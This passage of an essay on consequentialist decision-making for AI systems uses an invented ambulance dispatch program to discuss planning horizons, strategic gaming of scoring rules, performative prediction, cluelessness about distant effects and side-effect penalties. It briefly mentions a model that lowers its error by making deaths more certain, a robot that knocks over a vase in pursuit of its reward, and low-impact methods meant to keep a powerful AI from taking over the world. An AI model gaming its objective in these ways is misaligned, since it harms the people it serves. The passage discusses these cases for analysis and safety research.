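At a horizon of two steps, the wider sanction looks best because it cuts the bridge between the extremists and the moderates. But it also creates resentment that spreads through the network from the best-connected account. By a horizon of 10 steps, the narrower sanction is better, and it remains better at all longer horizons. A planner that looks only two steps ahead therefore has a regret of about 0.32.

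Under the published equations, the wider sanction scores worse in the third step alone, at about –0.109 against –0.093 before discounting. Its early gains keep its total ahead until the seventh step, when it falls behind. A horizon that extends only as far as the backlash would therefore still rank the wrong option first.

Looking further ahead does not help if the planner's model is too coarse. If the model merges the extremists and the connector into one point, the planner can only sanction all three or none of them. This rules out the best option, so the planner has the same regret at any depth.

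Kanwal and colleagues constructed this model without platform data, choosing the five accounts and all the constants themselves. Without the resentment term, the wider sanction would stay ahead at every horizon. The example proves that a short horizon can reverse a ranking, but not that moderators' decisions often reverse in this way. The model assumes that the planner knows exactly how resentment spreads. A real platform would have to estimate this, and could be wrong at any horizon.

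### How far ahead a program has to look

If a program discounts later steps, its designers can calculate how much the steps beyond the horizon could matter. Suppose the value of each step lies between –1 and 1, the discount factor is γ, and the program counts steps 0 to *H*. The omitted steps can add or subtract at most

γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + γᴴ⁺³ + … = γᴴ⁺¹ / (1 – γ)

To keep this error below 0.01, the program needs a horizon of 65 steps if γ is 0.9 and 916 steps if γ is 0.99. A step may be a minute or a year, depending on the model.

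Comparing two options requires a slightly longer horizon, because their totals could be wrong in opposite directions. A lead of 0.01, like B's over A, is certain only if the error in each total is below 0.005. That takes 72 steps at 0.9 and 985 at 0.99.

These are worst-case figures, and a shorter horizon is often enough. In the moderation example, the steps after the tenth could change a total by almost 3.5 according to the formula, but they change the wider sanction's total by only 0.24. The guarantee also comes entirely from the discounting, and whether a program may give later lives less weight is a separate ethical question. The formula also doesn't protect against a wrong model. If callers learn the rule at step 10, a program with a horizon of 65 will calculate the remaining steps from probabilities that no longer hold.

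### How people respond to a scoring rule

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this kind of damage in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones, and models used these records to predict traits such as income. Participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some learned more than others about how the model worked, and when people knew the rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by an average of 23 per cent.

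The researchers also built a model designed to account for gaming, and disclosure reduced its performance by only about 8 per cent. To build it, they paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, which showed how hard each habit was to fake. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to change than complex patterns such as the variation in call length. The model then gave less weight to signals that were easy to fake. This made it fit the original data less well but fit better after people had responded.

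A dispatch service could similarly rely less on single words and more on whether a caller's answers to several questions fit together. The Kenyan percentages may not apply to dispatch calls, since a frightened caller has far more at stake than a participant earning a few shillings, but also less time to prepare. Gaming can also be expensive outside experiments. Björkegren and colleagues cite Colombia, where local officials learned how a formula decided who was eligible for a welfare programme. The resulting manipulation amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

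To predict how people will game a rule, a designer needs a theory of their behaviour. Much of the research assumes that people rationally weigh benefits against drawbacks, but *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that their behaviour departs substantially from this. Some responses are beneficial, and *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) notes that research on strategic behaviour separates pure gaming from productive improvement. For example, a caller who learns that the program asks about breathing might check the patient's breathing before phoning, which gives the program better data.

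### When predictions change what they predict

A common remedy for spoiled data is to retrain the model on recent cases. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this succeeds. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Each model θ therefore produces its own distribution of cases, D(θ), and its "performative risk" is its average error on the cases it produces:

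PR(θ) = E[error of θ on case *z*], with *z* drawn from D(θ)

Retraining fits each new model to the cases that the previous model produced. A model is stable if retraining on its own cases gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if the error function curves upwards steeply enough around its minimum, its slope doesn't change too abruptly, and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Together these conditions determine a factor that limits how far the model can be from the stable one after each round, as a fraction of the distance before it. If the factor is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance, but if it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

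Retraining a model on the outcomes that follow its forecasts can fail to correct its errors. Suppose every driver avoids a road when its congestion forecast is high and takes it when the forecast is low. A high forecast leaves the road empty, so the retrained model forecasts low congestion, and drivers fill the road. The forecasts keep alternating between high and low, and each one is wrong. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version of this example, in which no stable model exists.

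Even a stable model may not be the best one. In another of their examples, a model forecasts a yes-or-no event whose probability depends partly on the forecast. With both constants set to 0.2, the probability in one group is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. In the other group, it is 0.3 minus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast falls below 0.5.

| Model | Forecast | Resulting probability | Average squared error |
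|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Lowest possible error | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is exactly right, but a forecast that is too high has a lower average error because it pushes the event closer to certainty, and near-certain events are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the model with the lowest error are close together when people respond only weakly. But a dispatch model could reduce its error by making deaths more certain, so a health service has to judge it by lives saved and not by accuracy alone.

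Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends the theory to strong responses. He assumes that the average outcome has two parts: a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. For example, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on its quality and partly on the platform's prediction, because the platform gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch.

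If the outcome is the signal plus twice the prediction, ordinary retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. Hardt controls this by penalising large predictions. With a penalty weight of 4, each new prediction is (signal + 2 × old prediction) / 5, and the predictions settle at a third of the signal.

Such a model would rank cases correctly but get the sizes of the predictions wrong. The ambulance program can compare A with B by rank alone, but to subtract a coverage loss of 0.06, it needs the gain measured in lives. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure how strong the feedback is, so designers can correct the sizes if the feedback is constant. Gaming is harder to handle because his result allows a model to change how often each kind of call comes in, but callers who exaggerate also change how a given description relates to the patient's condition. If that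 relationship keeps shifting, the model may never settle.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Software, like people, can respond to an intervention. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed an experiment from spring 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of its users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. In a sample of 200,000 users, about 18 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with about 2 per cent of the control group.

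The reminders increased treated users' late-night use by 14.75 per cent and their overall use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign week. Use stayed higher for several weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues think the recommendation algorithm had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders supplied the missing evidence, and the algorithm then recommended more such videos.

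Because the platform assigned users at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use. The evidence for the explanation is weaker because the platform did not randomly switch off the algorithm's learning. Luo and colleagues had to infer the role of that learning from changes in users' feeds and differences between groups of users. An ordinary one-week test would have shown that the campaign was backfiring, but not that the effect would outlast the campaign.

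### Judging a policy instead of single acts

Since callers respond to the pattern of the program's choices and not to any one dispatch, designers should compare whole policies, scoring each on the situations that would arise if it were in force:

choose the policy π that maximises E[U(*x*, π(*x*))], with situations *x* drawn from D(π)

Here U(*x*, π(*x*)) is the value of what the policy does in situation *x*. This has the same structure as performative risk, with the value of outcomes in place of prediction error. Evaluating one act at a time would instead use the same distribution of situations for every policy.

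The change can reverse the ranking of two policies. A policy that ranks callers by their words may do best on last year's calls but do worse than a cruder policy on the calls people would make in response to it. The estimated loss of 0.06 lives from the longer absence at A also depends on an assumption about how the program will handle the calls that come in meanwhile, so a different policy for those calls would change the figure.

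Staff adapt too. A dispatcher might check the program's advice carefully in the first week and accept it without reading it by the tenth, so a good result in the first month is weak evidence about the second year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reports that experiments on algorithmic advice have historically ignored this adaptation, and proposes a trial design that measures how decisions change as people gain experience with an algorithm.

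### The transplant surgeon

A well-known thought experiment tests the limits of this way of judging. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and a healthy visitor's organs would save all five. Killing the visitor would mean a net gain of four lives, so an outcome-based rule that counts only these six people would choose it.

Consequentialists often reply that the rule leaves out some consequences. If people knew that surgeons did this, they would avoid hospitals, and more than four of them would die as a result. Rule consequentialism builds this reply into the theory. In *Acts and Consequences*, Chandler-Haines (2016) lists "expectation effects" among five prominent objections to act consequentialism and answers that act consequentialists can also anticipate these effects.

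Judging policies rules out killing visitors openly, but it doesn't necessarily rule out killing them only when nobody will find out. If exposure has probability *q* and would lead to *L* deaths through lost trust, each killing has an expected gain of 4 – *qL* lives. If *L* is 1,000, the expected gain is positive whenever *q* is below 0.4 per cent.

A policy is much less likely to stay secret than a single act. If each killing had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of a hundred came to light would be 63 per cent. A program would also leave its instructions in code and logs that investigators could read. Judging policies therefore avoids the mistake of treating a repeated act as if it happened once. But the verdict still depends on estimates of *q* and *L*, so part of the problem becomes predicting how society would respond.

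Trust in organ donation can fall quickly after a scandal. In October 2024, CBS News reported on the aftermath of allegations that a medical team in Kentucky had nearly taken organs from a living man. In the week after the media coverage, an average of 170 people a day left the US national donor registry, ten times as many as in the same week of 2023. Withdrawals rose by 700 per cent after a 2025 *New York Times* series on similar cases, according to Donate Life America figures cited in the Center for Health Journalism's *Here's who suffers most when thousands opt out of organ donor lists*.

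These figures count registrations, which are hard to convert into lives. Most people who leave a registry would never have become donors, because few deaths happen in circumstances that allow donation. Some may return later. A designer would need to know how many leave for good, how many of those would have donated, and how many patients each donor would have saved.

A German scandal shows how hard it can be even to identify the cause of a decline in organ donation. In 2012 it emerged that doctors had gamed the allocation rule by falsifying patients' data to move them up the waiting list for organs. *Impact of gender and professional education on attitudes towards financial incentives*, a study of German students, attributes a further fall in donation rates to the scandal. In another survey, *Attitudes and knowledge about post-mortem organ donation*, 23.2 per cent of medical students, health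 sciences students and trainee nurses said the scandals had worsened their attitude.

Esser, Kolbrink and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals*, doubt that lost public trust explains the one-third fall in donations since 2010. Public support for donation stayed high, and the number of people with donor cards almost doubled within a decade. Between 2010 and 2015, the number of potential donors rose by 13.9 per cent, while hospitals reported 18.6 per cent fewer of them. Esser and colleagues conclude that the main problem was hospitals failing to recognise and report donors. These findings are good evidence against a simple collapse of public support, but the scandal may still have contributed, since doctors who had lost confidence in the system might also have reported fewer donors.

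If experts can't agree on how much a real scandal reduced trust, a program's forecast of *L* for a hypothetical killing deserves little confidence. The service also can't improve that forecast by experiment, the way it could improve a coverage estimate or a scoring rule. Many critics would add that the killing is wrong even if nobody finds out. Designers who want to rule out the killing regardless of the forecast have to use a hard constraint.

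## Distant effects and when they may be ignored

Once the invented ambulance program counts the loss of coverage, B leads A by 0.01 lives. That figure covers the two patients and the people who call while the ambulance is away. It leaves out all later effects of the choice, which some philosophers argue are almost certain to be far larger than 0.01 lives.

### How small acts change who is born

G. E. Moore pointed out in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that anyone who calls an act right because of its foreseeable effects has to assume that the unforeseeable ones would not reverse the verdict. He tentatively defended that assumption. He thought an act's own influence might shrink to "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area", because later events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act we choose. In 1973 J. J. C. Smart made the claim more confidently, comparing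 remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond. Smart's reason for needing the claim, quoted in Norcross's *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future* (1990), is that we usually don't know whether remote consequences will be good or bad, so we can't know what to do unless we can leave them out.

The pond comparison leaves out human conception. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of the rest of both people's journeys, which slightly delays or advances other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds almost always means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting child will act differently from the one who would otherwise have existed, and so will affect further conceptions. Greaves expects the number of changed identities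 to grow with each generation. An ambulance disturbs many more journeys than a pedestrian does, because drivers pull over for it, so the choice between A and B would change who is born even if both patients died.

James Lenman gave the best-known version of this objection in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit spares a pregnant woman called Angie, who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, points out that the case is not unusual. Hitler had roughly 2¹⁰⁰ lines of descent from Angie's generation, far more than the number of people then alive, so most people of that time who have any twentieth-century descendants were his ancestors. Lenman also answers Smart by arguing that ancestry makes an act's effects multiply. Moore wrote before anyone understood the genetics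 behind this.

Lenman aimed the argument at consequentialism itself. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Lenman (2009), he argues that if right and wrong depend on actual consequences, nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because the Holocaust also changed who was born afterwards. Since we can tell, the argument goes, the theory must be false. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2024) questions the theory's assumption that there is a definite fact about what would have followed from an act nobody performed.

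This form of the argument does not apply to a program that uses expected consequences, because the program does not need to know the actual ones. Its designers still need a reason to believe that they have not left a very large term out of the expected consequences.

### Unknown effects with an expected value of zero

Greaves uses random walks to argue that an act's unforeseen good and bad effects are unlikely to balance out completely. Suppose each unforeseen effect adds or subtracts one life, with equal probability and independently of the others. After 100 effects, the net total is on average about 8 lives from zero, and after 10,000 it is about 80. Most of the effects cancel, but the average remainder grows with the square root of their number. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

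The expected total, however, is zero at every stage, and an expected-utility calculation uses only that total. Norcross shows this with a dictator who lets a visitor decide whether a prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. The dictator has tied the fate of each other prisoner to Smith's by a separate coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the prisoner shares Smith's fate, and if it landed tails, he gets the opposite one. The visitor never learns how the coins landed.

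| Other prisoners | Expected survivors if Smith lives | Expected survivors if Smith dies | Chance that sparing Smith leaves fewer alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 7,000,000 | 3,500,001 | 3,500,000 | 49.985% |

With seven million other prisoners, sparing Smith is barely more likely than not to leave more people alive. Its expected advantage is still one life, and Norcross thinks the choice is as clear as it was with one other prisoner.

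Greaves calls cases like this simple cluelessness. Helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is equally plausible that refusing to help her would. If we give each such possibility and its counterpart the same probability, the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the expected difference between the acts.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The unrestricted principle contradicts itself. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" makes the probability of red one half, while dividing them into ten colours makes it one tenth. Greaves replies that this contradiction rules out only the unrestricted version. Statisticians rely on some form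 of indifference whenever they analyse a medical trial starting from "flat" initial probabilities. Without it, we could not criticise someone who was 90 per cent sure, for no reason, that helping old ladies prevents dictators.

The reply is convincing for effects that work through traffic and chance meetings, where the mirror-image story is the same except that the options are swapped. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), however, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, accepts the distinction but finds exact equality too strict, because helping the old lady makes it more likely that you will befriend her or fall in love with her son. He therefore asks only that we have no reason to expect one act's unforeseeable consequences to be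 systematically and substantially better. This is sensible when the foreseeable difference is large, but when it is 0.01 lives, an effect too small to call substantial could still reverse the ranking.

### Reasons on both sides

Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to expect systematically better distant effects from one option, different reasons to expect them from the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. The standard estimate of its cost-effectiveness counted only the deaths it prevents among children under five. But children who survive may have children of their own, and lower child mortality changes how many children families choose to have. If the population ends up larger, there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be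 bad.

Mirror-image stories do not help here, because the arguments that the world has too many people are not simply the reverse of the arguments that it has too few. Greaves also sees no plausible principle that requires us to give a claim a probability of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive. A dispatch service faces the same problem if the patient at A is young enough to have children and the patient at B is not.

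Greaves explores the idea that a reasonable person in this position has a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Suppose some functions in the set put the expected far difference (B minus A) at –5 lives and others at +5. Overall, A then leads by 4.99 lives under the former and B by 5.01 under the latter. A liberal rule forbids an option only if some alternative beats it under every function, so it permits both dispatches. A restrictive rule forbids an option if an alternative beats it under any function, so it permits neither. A third rule treats it as indeterminate whether either dispatch is permitted. Greaves thinks the third best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable, but none of the three rules determines which patient to choose.

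Designers could instead use one precise probability function. The program would then always produce an answer, but another team with the same evidence could choose a different function, and its program could send the ambulance to the other patient. Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. Deciding which degree to take or whether to give up caffeine has the same structure, and few people find those decisions paralysing.

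### Acting without an estimate

Some replies defend consequentialism without helping anyone decide what to do. Dorsey (2012) argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world. He may be right, but his argument doesn't help a dispatcher with one ambulance and two calls decide where to send it.

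Chappell (2023) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection* that if we have no idea what an act's long-term effects will be, they count neither for nor against it, and we should decide on the reasons we can see. Saving a child has an expected value of one life saved until a sceptic shows that some other figure is better supported. Lenman had called such a visible benefit a drop in the ocean of total consequences, but Chappell answers that a life has the same absolute value however much else is at stake. Citing the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, he also warns that using sets of probability functions could leave us with as much reason to support a "For Malaria Foundation" as the real Against Malaria Foundation.

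Chappell is surely right that vague worries about the unknown shouldn't override a visible benefit. But which effects are visible depends on where people have looked. The first version of the ambulance program would have treated A's advantage as visible and the loss of coverage as unknown, although the service could estimate that loss from its own records.

In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) argues on statistical grounds that we may know almost nothing about the total consequences of one act and still have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. To see how this could work for a policy, suppose each decision gains 0.01 lives and also has an independent distant effect, equally likely to be +5 or −5 lives. Over a million decisions, the expected gain is 10,000 lives, with a standard deviation of 5,000. The policy has about a 98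 per cent chance of coming out ahead, whereas a single decision has only an even chance. But repetition averages out only the random effects. If each decision also caused a systematic distant loss of 0.02 lives, the expected result over a million decisions would be a net loss of 10,000 lives.

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) separate two problems that cluelessness creates, one about being unable to decide and the other about how demanding it is to decide. Their solution relies on the difference between procedural and substantive rationality, roughly the difference between deciding in a sensible way and choosing the option one has most reason to choose. They argue that simple decision rules are often rational for clueless agents. A health service could similarly defend the way its program decides without claiming that each dispatch maximises total value.

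Friederich suggests reducing cluelessness by ignoring effects that depend on a coincidence of countless unrelated details, such as a particular child being conceived because a pedestrian was delayed. He would individually investigate the effects that occur under a wide range of conditions, as when a switch turns on a lamp. The charity evaluator GiveWell has investigated such effects for bednets. It looked at whether they increase mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, distort local markets, create problems of unequal treatment, or draw skilled workers away from more urgent tasks, and concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefit.

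Friederich argues that delicate effects can be ignored partly because countless other events could equally be called "the" cause. That matters for blame, but it does not make the act's effect any smaller, so a program that maximises expected value has to rely on the symmetry argument instead. Friederich's advice about robust effects suits narrow domains well, since designers can list the ways their system might systematically change things and check each one. However, they can check only effects that have had time to appear. Friederich acknowledges this problem in the case of solar geoengineering, where even a limited trial might weaken governments' willingness to cut emissions.

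### When the rest of the world drops out

These arguments lead to a condition that designers can write down. Suppose the total value of an option is the value of what happens inside the domain plus the value of what happens outside it:

total value = near value + far value

By the rules of expected value, the expected lead of B over A is then

Δtotal = Δnear + Δfar

where each Δ is the expected value for B minus the expected value for A. B remains the better option whenever Δfar is greater than –Δnear. Designers who don't know which option the distant effects favour can use a stricter test, which is that the local ranking holds whenever the size of Δfar is smaller than Δnear. For the ambulance, the expected far difference has to be smaller than 0.01 lives.

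Only the difference between the options matters, so the program can ignore even enormous expected effects on the future if they are equal for both dispatches. It can also ignore the spread of the far difference. If that difference is equally likely to be +5 or –5 lives, its mean is zero and B still leads by 0.01. But if the designers know only that the far difference lies between –5 and +5, Δtotal lies between –4.99 and +5.01, and the calculation doesn't show which option is better.

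If the program used the midpoint of that range, which is also zero, it would be applying the principle of indifference to the kind of case where Greaves finds it implausible. The result would also depend on rough guesses about the endpoints. If somebody revised the upper limit from 5 to 4.9, the midpoint would become –0.05 and the ambulance would go to A.

Designers have several ways to show that the far difference is small. One is to show independence, which means that the probabilities of distant outcomes are the same whichever option the program takes. If the ambulance will be back at its base with the same crew and supplies by the next morning after either call, the choice doesn't affect how well it can answer calls from then on. Independence doesn't hold for the patients, because a survivor goes on affecting the world.

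Symmetry is a weaker condition that allows the choice to change the future a great deal, provided that every possible distant difference is exactly as probable as its opposite. This is Greaves's simple case, and it covers the drivers who pull over and the children they later conceive.

It would also be enough for effects to fade over time, and Shiller argues that they do, as Moore claimed, if genuine chance is common in nature. He imagines two coins, one that lands heads 98 per cent of the time and one that lands tails 98 per cent of the time. Whenever a coin lands against its bias, the next toss uses the other coin. The starting coin's effect on the probability of heads shrinks by 4 per cent with each toss, so after a hundred tosses the result matches that coin's bias just under 51 per cent of the time. Shiller thinks that chance events between Angie's time and Hitler's had a similar effect.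 Sparing her changed whether Hitler himself could exist, but perhaps hardly changed the probability that somebody like him would.

Here the difference between the two futures itself gets smaller, whereas the bound on omitted steps in a discounted calculation relies on the designers giving later effects less weight. If the world is deterministic, Shiller's argument does not apply, though a program that cannot predict the outcomes may still get a mean of zero from symmetry.

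Even a faded effect may be too large to ignore when the near difference is small. Shiller gives a change of 10⁻²⁰ in the probability of a genocide as an example of an effect that isn't massive, and for another purpose he assumes a future population of up to a few quintillion. If a disaster would cut short a quintillion lives, changing its probability by 10⁻²⁰ changes the expected number of lives lost by 10¹⁸ × 10⁻²⁰ = 0.01, which equals B's whole lead. Faded effects would be much less likely to reverse a choice that saves a hundred people than to reverse this one. Methods that limit how much a system changes its surroundings may also help by reducing the far difference itself.

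All of this assumes that near and far value add up. Suppose that a remote community will survive only if at least three of its members do, and that its survival is all that counts. One plan saves two members for certain, while a riskier plan has an even chance of saving three or none. Another member is travelling abroad, and neither plan affects whether he will come home. If he does, the safe plan ensures that the community survives. If he doesn't, only the risky plan can save it. The best choice therefore depends on whether his return is more likely than not, so independence alone isn't enough to justify ignoring what happens far away. Theories that value average wellbeing or equality between generations raise the same problem, because the value of helping one person depends on how well off everyone else is.

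### Deciding inside a small world

The statistician L. J. Savage examined what it means to decide within a partial model in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Following the proverb "look before you leap" to its limit would mean choosing a complete plan for life after considering every possible state of the world. Savage thought that nobody could plan a picnic or play chess that way. People instead decide within what he called a small world, which ignores many of the distinctions in the full or "grand" world.

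An outcome treated as final in a small world can lead to many different futures in the grand world. The dispatch program, for example, assigns "the patient at A survives" a value of 1 and considers nothing after it. That value is adequate only if it reflects the average value of the futures that could follow, or if the error does not change how the program ranks its options.

Ignoring distant effects often won't change the program's choice. Let the full value of saving a life be 1 + *k*, where *k* is the expected value of the life's distant effects. If *k* is the same for everybody the program might save, A scores 0.14 × (1 + *k*) and B scores 0.15 × (1 + *k*). B scores higher whenever *k* is above –1, so the designers can choose between the patients without knowing whether *k* is 3 or 300. If *k* is below –1, saving a life does more harm than good overall, and the program would do best to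 hold the ambulance back. The overpopulation worry is therefore a much stronger objection to running an ambulance service than to choosing one caller over another.

The result depends on *k* being equal for all patients. If saving the patient at A were worth 5 per cent more than saving anyone else, A's gain would rise from 0.20 to 0.21, leaving 0.15 after the loss of coverage and producing a tie. A health service might well refuse to rank patients by their likely descendants, because that would treat some people as worth more than others. This concern for fairness is a good reason to use the same *k* for everyone, but it is not evidence that the distant effects are equal.

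Savage admitted that he could not state criteria for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might always depend on judgement and experience. Designers who use the near-and-far condition at least know to look for any systematic difference between the options that lies outside the model.

### Local calculation and discounting

Della Foresta (2020), in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute paper *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, argues that machines can focus on the local effects of their actions. Critics object that a consequentialist machine would have to be virtually omniscient. Della Foresta replies that they exaggerate how much information is morally relevant. On this view, the aim is a machine at least as ethical as a person, and people manage to be consistent consequentialists although they are further from omniscience than machines are. Machines could use rules of thumb, such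 as choosing whatever most benefits the local community, and could give priority to their immediate surroundings, with distant consequences "heavily discounted".

He is writing mainly about future machines with general intelligence, but the proposal fits a narrow system better. An ambulance service has data only on local effects, and an option that saves more nearby lives is a reasonable choice when nothing suggests systematic harm elsewhere. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because a thousand copies of one program will all make the same mistake, whereas a thousand people who ignore distant effects will make different mistakes, some of which offset one another. An unnoticed harm of 0.01 lives per decision is negligible for one person making one choice, but it adds up to ten lives over a thousand decisions.

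Della Foresta describes two networked self-driving cars on a crowded motorway. When a third vehicle threatens one of them, which is carrying five people, the other drives itself and its single occupant off the road to make room. This is the right choice if we count only the people harmed in the incident. But Della Foresta observes that buyers might prefer a car that always protects its occupants. If they therefore refused to buy the self-sacrificing model and kept driving themselves, more people might die in ordinary crashes. A calculation limited to the motorway would miss this effect, even though it is neither random nor especially remote.

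"Heavily discounted" can also mean two things. Designers may give a distant effect less weight because it is less likely to happen, or because it happens later. Both reasons can lead to the same formula. If an effect has a 3 per cent chance each year of ceasing to matter, its expected value shrinks by 3 per cent a year, just as it would if the designers gave each year 3 per cent less weight than the year before.

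Expected value normally includes discounting for uncertainty, but the discount has to follow the evidence. People may forget a policy within five years, while a toxic metal in the soil lasts for centuries, so a single rate will not suit both. A program can also easily count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose a measure has a 60 per cent chance of saving one life in fifty years. Its expected value is 0.6 lives. If the program then applies a discount rate of 3 per cent a year because the future is uncertain, the figure falls to about 0.14.

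Discounting outcomes only because they come later is a contested ethical position. At 3 per cent a year, one life today outweighs 369 lives in two hundred years, even if it is certain that the program could save them. The economist Frank Ramsey called this kind of discounting ethically indefensible in 1928. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. At that rate, a life in two hundred years still counts as 0.82 of a life today. A public ambulance service would need a separate argument for treating a later patient as worth less, even if, as some philosophers think, people are permitted to care more about those close to them.

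A discount rate can also decide a case that the evidence leaves open. Suppose the far difference lies somewhere between –5 and +5 lives, and all of it falls at least 211 years from now. A rate of 3 per cent shrinks both limits to less than 0.01, so B wins whatever the distant effects are, even though the designers have learned nothing about them. This result would be sound if the rate stood for a real chance that the effects will never happen. But if the designers chose the rate to keep the calculation manageable, the program would be sending the ambulance to B because of a number that nobody had tested.

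### Permissible to ignore and known to be harmless

A designer may be entitled to leave an effect out without knowing that it is harmless. Lenman used a similar distinction against his critics, arguing that it makes no sense to treat having no idea whether an act will be wonderful or catastrophic like knowing that it makes no difference. Chappell replies that the distinction should affect our attitudes, even if we end up doing the same thing in both cases. On this view, we should feel much more anguish in the uncertain case and wish much more strongly for information.

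How designers should treat an omitted effect depends on why they omitted it. If they left it out because it is symmetrical, there is probably nothing further to investigate. If they left it out because nobody could estimate it, they should record that and reconsider when evidence appears. How hard they should look for evidence depends on the scale of the decision. Chappell suggests that a small donor with little chance of settling the population question may reasonably ignore it, while a grant-maker directing billions of dollars has more reason to investigate. Similarly, a dispatcher with two callers waiting should not stop to research effects on population, but a health service choosing one policy for every call has more time to do so, and its decision affects many more calls.

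The distinction also limits what the service can truthfully claim. If the far difference has an expected value of zero, the service can say that sending the ambulance to B maximises expected lives overall. If the service knows only that the difference lies between –5 and +5, it can say only that sending the ambulance to B maximises expected lives among the people and over the period that the program counts.

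## Keeping side effects small

The invented ambulance service has so far tried to estimate the effects that its program leaves out, but it could also try to make them smaller. If a system changes little beyond what its task requires, its options are less likely to differ much in their effects on the rest of the world, and a calculation limited to the task leaves out less. Researchers have mostly tried to do this by subtracting a penalty from the system's score whenever the system changes its surroundings.

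### The vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns points only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over when that is the quickest way across. A metric that scores only one part of a large environment gives every other part a value of zero by default. The robot's designers could deduct points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible accident in advance.

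A general penalty on side effects might work for two reasons. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change will probably make things worse. Side effects are also similar across tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. The first reason is weaker at the scene of an emergency, because an ambulance is sent there to change the situation.

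Most proposals share one form:

total score = task reward – weight × distance between the actual state and a baseline state

The baseline is the state of the world that counts as undisturbed. Designers have to choose it, decide how to measure distance from it, and set how heavily to penalize that distance.

One alternative is to penalise a system's potential influence. Amodei and colleagues considered measuring this influence by empowerment, which is how precisely an agent's possible actions control its future state. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses offers only two choices, pressing it or not, so it counts as a single bit of empowerment. A robot could also lower its penalty by smashing a vase, because it would no longer have the option of smashing it later.

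### Low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the general form as U = u – μR, where u is the score for the task, R measures the system's impact and μ is the weight given to R. They wanted a definition that would hold even for a very powerful AI, so they put an upper limit on u and none on R. A large enough impact therefore always outweighs success at the task.

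Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the system was never switched on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The system compares how likely each future world is if the signal gets through with how likely it is if the signal is blocked. They describe these worlds by millions or billions of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, rather than by every atom, because any action moves some atoms. In one version, R is the largest difference that switching the system on makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. They hope that no system could take over the world without disturbing some of them.

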